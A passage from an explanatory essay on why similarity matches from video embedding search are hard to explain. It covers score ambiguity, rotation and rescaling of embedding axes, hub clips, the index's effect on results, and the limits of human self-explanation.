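For this kind of browsing, an unexplained match may not be a defect. Masson and Olesen, in *Digital Access as Archival Reconstitution*, consider the role of serendipity in how people find meaning in an archive. The artist Geert Mul, whose work inspired SEMIA, chose approximate matches over exact ones. An artist can use a surprising pair without knowing why the software matched it, but a historian claiming that two films share a style needs to know what the software compared.

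### The same answer for different reasons

Human judgements can validate a model's ranking for a particular question and kind of clip, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model produced it. Suppose two clips in an odd-one-out trial show filmed dogs walking, and the third is a sketch of a cat jumping. Everybody will pick the cat, whether they attend to the movement, the rendering or the animal. Almost any encoder will pick it too, so the agreement doesn't show which of these features the encoder used.

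People can also reach the same answer from different evidence. In *Sidewalk Moments*, Liu, Tan and Duarte (2026) took pairs of ten-second clips from first-person videos of city walks and asked people which moment seemed more engaging or more typical of the walk. In each pair, YouTube viewers had replayed one moment much more than the other. People picked the more replayed moment 85.7% of the time from the clips, 86.4% from a single blurred image made by averaging each clip's frames, and only 65.1% from keywords.

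This result is about engagement, but it also applies to similarity. An averaged image contains no frame order and shows movement only as blur. If an encoder gave the same answers as people who had watched the videos, that wouldn't show that it had used movement, because people didn't need movement either. Liu and colleagues did find 182 clips that a classifier got right with VideoMAE's features and wrong with the averaged image, compared with 463 where the reverse was true. The 182 clips tended to be scenes that changed more from frame to frame.

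A better test would use trials in which each property leads to a different answer. The animals from the three-axis example are enough to build one.

| Clip | Motion | Rendering | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walking | Film | Dog |
| B | Walking | Sketch | Cat |
| C | Jumping | Film | Cat |

Each pair of clips shares exactly one property. Someone judging by motion groups A and B and rejects C. Someone judging by rendering rejects B, and someone judging by the animal rejects A. The toy encoder with weights (1, 2, 1) gives A and C a cosine of 0.33 and the other two pairs −0.67, so B is the odd one out. With weights (2, 1, 1), C is the odd one out. SimMotion's real-footage pairs apply part of this idea, since people chose them for similar motion.

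Groups of judges could also get different instructions for the same trials. One group could attend to what the people are doing, a second to how they move and a third to how the clips look. An encoder's agreement with each group would then indicate whether its matches depend on action, motion or appearance, which a single set of judgements can't show.

Even these trials would identify only the property behind a match, not the specific cue. A person might pair A with B because the animals step in a similar rhythm, while an encoder might pair them because the animals cross the frame at the same speed. Separating these cues would require changing the speed while keeping the rhythm fixed, then checking whether the person and the encoder still agreed.

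## Why fast matching in many dimensions is hard to explain

A person who pairs two clips can usually give a reason, right or wrong, but an embedding search returns only a score and a ranking. Four separate difficulties make its matches hard to explain. The score combines many reasons for a match into one number, the coordinates behind it have no fixed meaning, the search has no intermediate steps, and people may lack words for what the clips share. Some of these difficulties are much easier to overcome than others.

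### One score for many different matches

With equal weights in the three-axis example, the query, a filmed clip of a walking dog, has the embedding (1, 1, 1). A sketch of the same dog walking is (1, −1, 1), and a film of it jumping is (−1, 1, 1). Both have a cosine of 1/3 with the query, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a clip differs from the query in style or in movement.

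The ambiguity grows quickly with more properties. If 20 yes-or-no properties all have equal weight, a clip that agrees with the query on 15 and disagrees on five gets a score of (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. There are 15,504 ways to choose the 15, and they all give the same score. Opitz and colleagues describe a similar problem in text search, where a high score may reflect the same meaning, a related topic or just the same words.

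The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we learn little from being told two things are similar until we know in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator might notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares more about their weight and the passengers care about the bags' destinations and owners. Once we know the respect, for instance that two bags both weigh 20 kilos, the word "similar" adds almost nothing.

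Goodman also argued that counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike if any grouping of things counts as a property. Suppose an archive has only three clips, A, B and C. A and B both belong to two groups, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, and every other pair also shares two groups. One pair is therefore more alike than another only if some properties count for more. Training does give properties different weights in an embedding, but the user can't see those weights.

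This first difficulty disappears if we know the axes, because we can then report each term of the cosine separately.

| Clip compared with the query | Motion | Rendering | Animal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking dog, sketch | +0.33 | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0.33 |
| Jumping dog, film | −0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0.33 |

Opitz and colleagues describe a text model, S3BERT, that produces a breakdown like this. Its designers choose aspects of meaning, and training gives each aspect its own section of the embedding. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different numbers of men lower it. Another section holds whatever the chosen aspects leave out, which helps keep the overall similarity close to the original model's.

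A video encoder could likewise have separate sections for motion, rendering and subject. But someone has to choose these aspects before training, and the leftover section, which holds everything else, may still account for much of a match. An encoder like V-JEPA 2 has no named sections.

### Rotating the axes

A short proof shows that, without named sections, we can't work out from the match scores alone which coordinates mean something.

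Let $R$ be a rotation, which is a matrix with $R^{\top}R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix that leaves every vector as it is. For any two embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a^{\top}R^{\top}R\,b = a^{\top}b = a\cdot b.$$

Setting $b = a$ gives $\lVert Ra\rVert = \lVert a\rVert$, so the lengths don't change either. Therefore

$$\cos(Ra, Rb) = \frac{(Ra)\cdot(Rb)}{\lVert Ra\rVert\,\lVert Rb\rVert} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \cos(a,b).$$

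If we rotate every embedding in an archive in the same way, all scores and rankings stay the same, but the individual numbers in each embedding change.

For example, suppose the first of two coordinates represents motion and the second rendering. A filmed walk is (1, 1) and a sketched walk is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, because they agree on motion and disagree on rendering. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns them into (0, √2) and (√2, 0). The dot product is still zero, but now both of its terms are zero, so the individual terms no longer show the agreement or the disagreement.

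Rotation can also make an explanation look much simpler than it is. We can always rotate the space so that the query lies along the first axis, and the cosine then depends on only one term. That term measures how closely the other clip aligns with the query, so it only restates that the clips match. A short list of contributions therefore explains little unless the axes are also meaningful for other queries.

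Some search systems rotate their embeddings. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) describes a compression method called RaBitQ. It subtracts the collection's average from each vector, rotates the result at random, and keeps only the sign of each number along with two extra values. The rotation spreads the information evenly over the coordinates, which makes searches of the compressed vectors more accurate. It also makes any single stored sign unlikely to represent something a person could name.

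### When rescaling changes the matches

Stretching some axes more than others changes the cosines between vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that training can fail to determine the amount of stretching. They studied a simple linear recommendation model, which gives each user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two.

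In the example below, rescaling multiplies the first number of each item by three and divides the user's first number by three.

| Version | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | User's interest in items 1 and 2 | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and −1 | 0 |
| Rescaled | (1/3, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and −1 | 0.8 |

Both versions make the same predictions, but the items are unrelated in one and very similar in the other. Steck and colleagues proved that every such rescaling satisfies one common training objective equally well, so the resulting cosines are arbitrary. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. A second common objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, produces a unique set of cosines, but they say it is still an open question whether those cosines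 are the best measure of similarity.

They proved this only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. This could happen in VideoMAE, where the encoder's output passes through adjustable weights on its way to the decoder. Tripling one number in the output and dividing the corresponding weights by three would leave every predicted pixel the same but change the cosines between clips. Other parts of the training may favour one scaling, but there is no reason to expect that scaling to make similar clips match.

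Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is the training, not the cosine. If training scales every vector to length 1 before calculating the loss, as CLIP's does, a stretched set of embeddings no longer gives the same result. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues also suggest training for cosine similarity as one remedy.

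This is a good reason to trust cosines from an encoder trained on them, such as CLIP or CSD, more than cosines from VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2. Training on cosines doesn't make the coordinates easier to interpret, though, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every score unchanged.

### Where meaningful axes could come from

The rotation proof is about scores, but researchers with access to an encoder can also study its internal operations. Some of these treat each coordinate separately, so their results depend on the choice of axes. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and its length is √2. Rotation never changes a length, so the two results can't be rotated copies of each other. The network's computation may therefore depend on the choice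 of axes, at least in the layers that use such operations. The final embedding may have no preferred axes, even if earlier layers do.

We could also look at the embeddings of many clips together, because rotation turns the whole cloud of points without changing its shape. If most clips are combinations of a few recurring directions, a sparse autoencoder could find those directions whatever coordinates we started with. Given enough labelled pairs of clips that differ only in motion, we could also measure which way the embedding moves when the motion changes.

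The second difficulty therefore counts strongly against explaining a match by its largest coordinates, but much less against looking for meaningful directions. However, a property may not have a single direction. In V-JEPA 2, for instance, Joseph and colleagues had to change dozens of dimensions together to steer the direction of motion.

### A ranking without a chain of reasons

Comparing a query with a million stored embeddings of 768 numbers each takes 768 million multiplications, if the software has already scaled them all to length 1. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, adding up the products for each clip and sorting the totals. The search has no separate step for comparing how two clips move before comparing their subjects, as a film researcher might, so a complete record of it would contain only the 768 million products and a sorted list.

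The ranking can also depend on things that have little to do with the two clips, such as the arrangement of all the other embeddings and the index that software uses to avoid comparing the query with every clip.

### Clips that match almost everything

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied hubs, which are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. For each item, they counted $N_k$, the number of other items that have it among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, but in many dimensions a few items can have a far higher count while others are rarely among another item's nearest neighbours.

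They first tested this on 10,000 random points with normally distributed coordinates, using straight-line distance. The skewness of the counts, which is near zero when they are spread evenly around the average, rose from 0.1 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Points near the centre of the data are a little closer to everything, and this advantage matters more as dimensions are added.

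Cosine similarity produced no such hubs on the same random points, because it ignores distance from the centre. But it can produce hubs on real data. When Radovanović and colleagues used it to compare 2,000 film reviews, the counts had a skewness of 8.8.

A simple model shows how hubs can form under cosine similarity. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and combines a direction that all clips share with a direction of its own, at right angles to everything else. If the shared parts of clips $i$ and $j$ have sizes $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, their cosine is $\alpha_i\alpha_j$. Three clips with shared parts of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 then have these scores:

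- the 0.8 clip and the 0.7 clip: 0.56
- the 0.8 clip and the 0.6 clip: 0.48
- the 0.7 clip and the 0.6 clip: 0.42

The first clip is the nearest neighbour of both others, although it shares nothing with either except what all three have in common. Real clips share more specific features, but a weaker version of this effect is likely whenever an encoder places all its embeddings in a narrow region. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) argues that neural networks tend to place embeddings this way.

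*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured hubs in current image and audio embeddings, but not in video embeddings. The effect was mildest for DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, where the most popular 1% of images appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images never appeared. With DINOv3, the figures were eight times and 20%. Without hubs, they would be slightly above two times and below 1%.

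Hubs form when some regions are more crowded than others, not because of high dimension alone. Salvy and colleagues found none among points spread evenly over a sphere, even in many dimensions. Projecting real embeddings onto a sphere, which makes straight-line distance rank them the same way cosine does, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On average, the share of items that never appeared fell from 20% to 12%.

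An older method, ICDM, worked much better. It multiplies each distance by a correction for how crowded the item's surroundings are, so that items in dense regions no longer seem close to everything. The correction reduced the share of items that never appeared to almost zero.

Hubs are therefore one of the easier things to report. An archive could count how often each clip appears in searches with other clips and show that number beside the match. If a clip is a near neighbour of a tenth of the archive, its appearance in the results is weak evidence of a specific similarity to the query.

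### Matches that depend on the index

Searches of large archives rarely compare the query with every item. Martinico and colleagues explain that the most widely used methods search only part of the collection and are not guaranteed to find the true nearest neighbours. HNSW, one of the most popular, links each item to a limited number of others. A search starts at one item and keeps moving to linked items that are closer to the query. It can miss the best match if none of the links it follows lead there.

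The links can depend on the order in which items entered the index. Elliott and Clark (2024), in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, tested HNSW with typical default settings, mostly on text embeddings and product photographs. Changing only the insertion order shifted recall, the share of true nearest neighbours found, by up to 12 percentage points. In online shop catalogues, adding the product categories in a different order shifted it by up to 8 points. A video archive could likewise miss a match because its staff loaded nature films before sports footage.

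Hubs can also affect the route a search takes. In *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman found that searches in high-dimensional collections pass through a small, well-connected set of items, which they call a highway, much more often than through other items, especially early on. The effect was strong with straight-line distance and much weaker with cosine, so it may matter less for most embedding searches.

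Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the search without the index, comparing the query with every clip. If a different clip then ranks first, the index caused the original result, and there is no need to look for a reason in the encoder.

### Studying the encoder slowly

Most of the computation happens before the comparison starts, when the encoder turns each clip into an embedding. An encoder with a billion weights that applies each of them to 2,048 tokens performs about two trillion multiplications for one clip, more than 2,600 times as many as the scan of a million embeddings. The embeddings already determine how similar two clips are to the model, so the lack of steps in the comparison is less of an obstacle to explaining a match than it first seems.

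Researchers can study this earlier stage for as long as they like without slowing down the search. They can probe each layer, block attention, or run hundreds of altered versions of a clip through the same weights.

This mostly teaches them how the encoder behaves in general. To explain a particular match, they have to do a new analysis of that pair of clips, and two short clips can have nearly two and a half million pairs of tokens.

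### Movements without a name

Suppose an encoder pairs two clips because both walkers pause slightly before each step with the left foot. The word "walking" leaves out the pause, and "limping" may be wrong. Everyday language has few words for differences like this. Words for visual style are often imprecise too, since "warm" or "cinematic" can describe very different colour grades.

Specialists can describe motion and visual style more precisely. Choreographers can write down a dance in Labanotation, which records the direction, height and timing of each movement, and colourists can list the settings of a colour grade. But most people who search an archive can't use these descriptions, and the descriptions may not correspond to what the encoder responds to.

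Describing something you have seen can make it harder to recognise. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to write a description of the robber's face. Later, 38% of those who wrote a description picked out the right man, compared with 64% of those who hadn't. A replication by many laboratories in 2014 found a smaller effect. These studies were about faces, so they are only indirect evidence about movement.

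An explanation can also be visual. To test the pause, an editor could shorten it a little at a time and repeat the search after each change. If the match drops out of the top ten once the pause is shorter than a fifth of a second, a viewer can compare the versions just above and below that length and see what mattered, even without a name for it. People who rated the concepts in DANCE also preferred moving stick figures to written descriptions, which suggests that showing a movement helps.

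Comparing two results, as Hamilton and colleagues did with the guitar players, can simplify the explanation further. With equal weights in the three-axis example, a filmed walking cat scores 0.33 against the filmed walking dog, and a filmed jumping cat scores −0.33. Both results have the same rendering and the same animal, so motion accounts for the whole difference in score. To explain why one clip ranked above another, we can ignore everything they have in common, which may be most of what is in the frame.

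Edited clips have their own weaknesses. Shortening a pause also changes the clip's rhythm and length, and a video generator may introduce other changes that nobody notices. A viewer comparing the two versions might also pick up on the wrong difference. The evidence would be more convincing if the same edit had the same effect with several walkers.

### Burrell on scale and human reasoning

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque. A company may keep it secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to understand it, or its mathematical optimisation in many dimensions may not match the scale and style of human reasoning. The third problem remains even for an expert with full access to the code.

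One of her examples was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two closed loops, but the network doesn't divide the task into parts like loops and bars. Her description also fits video embeddings. Meta has published the weights of V-JEPA 2, which removes the secrecy, but people can't tell from a list of weights why two clips matched.

Matches are harder to explain when the model is secret. A customer who can only send clips to a commercial model and receive embeddings can test altered clips, but can't probe the model's layers or trace a score back through the network.

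Embeddings are hard to explain mainly because their parts have no names, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't account for Burrell's mismatch. More dimensions make an explanation longer, but anyone can check a shop receipt with 768 lines because every line has a name and a price. Even an embedding with three numbers would be puzzling if someone had rotated its axes. Models like S3BERT and DANCE achieve a partial translation by building in concepts that people already use, so the mismatch doesn't prove that translation is impossible.

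### How well people explain their own choices

People's accounts of their own judgements are often unreliable, so a person's explanation of why two clips look alike may be a poor standard to hold an embedding search to.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. All four pairs were identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned a pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

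Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested a visual judgement more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some trials secretly swapped it for the other. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

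Neither experiment asked people why two movements looked alike. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no real difference to report, and position may have affected them only because they examined the pairs from left to right. A film editor who says she matched two shots because both show a raised arm may well be right. Still, the experiments show that people can sincerely give specific, confident explanations that are false.

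It may be fair to expect more of a video model than of a person, because the two can be checked in different ways. A person can answer follow-up questions using concepts that other people share. An encoder can't, but it normally gives the same embedding every time it processes the same clip, and it has no memory of earlier tests. A researcher can therefore test it on a thousand small changes to a clip, whereas a person would grow tired and start to remember the clips.

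An editor's or a model's stated reason for a match is more credible if it predicts what happens when a clip is changed. If an editor says that two shots match because of a raised arm, lowering the arm should make the shots seem less alike to that editor.

### Hard, expensive or impossible

People use "unexplainable" for three different situations, and more research or faster computers would help with only some of them.

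Some explanations are **impossible** to give from the available information. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.33 which of the three properties differed, or find the original axes from a table of cosines. Access to the encoder can remove these limits. Other explanations are impossible because they would be false. SemanticMoments on DINOv2 ignores frame order, so the direction in which a door moves can't be the reason for any of its matches.

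Other explanations require only a known calculation, but a very large one. Suppose a user wants to test ten altered versions of each of the top five results. That takes 50 extra runs of the encoder, or about 100 trillion multiplications if each run takes two trillion. This is more than 130,000 times the work of the original search, not counting the work of making the altered clips. It could be worthwhile for a disputed match in a copyright case, but not for every search in an archive. Faster hardware and better shortcuts would make it more practical.

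In the remaining cases, which are **hard**, we have the numbers and enough computing power for the calculation, but don't know how to turn the result into something a person can understand. Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder is one example. Better methods may solve these problems, or there may be no short answer. If 768 terms contributed equally to a score, any ten would account for only 1.3% of it, so a brief explanation would leave out nearly everything. A better set of axes might concentrate most of the score in a few terms. Researchers could measure this by keeping only the ten largest terms for each pair of clips and counting how many of the original matches remain.
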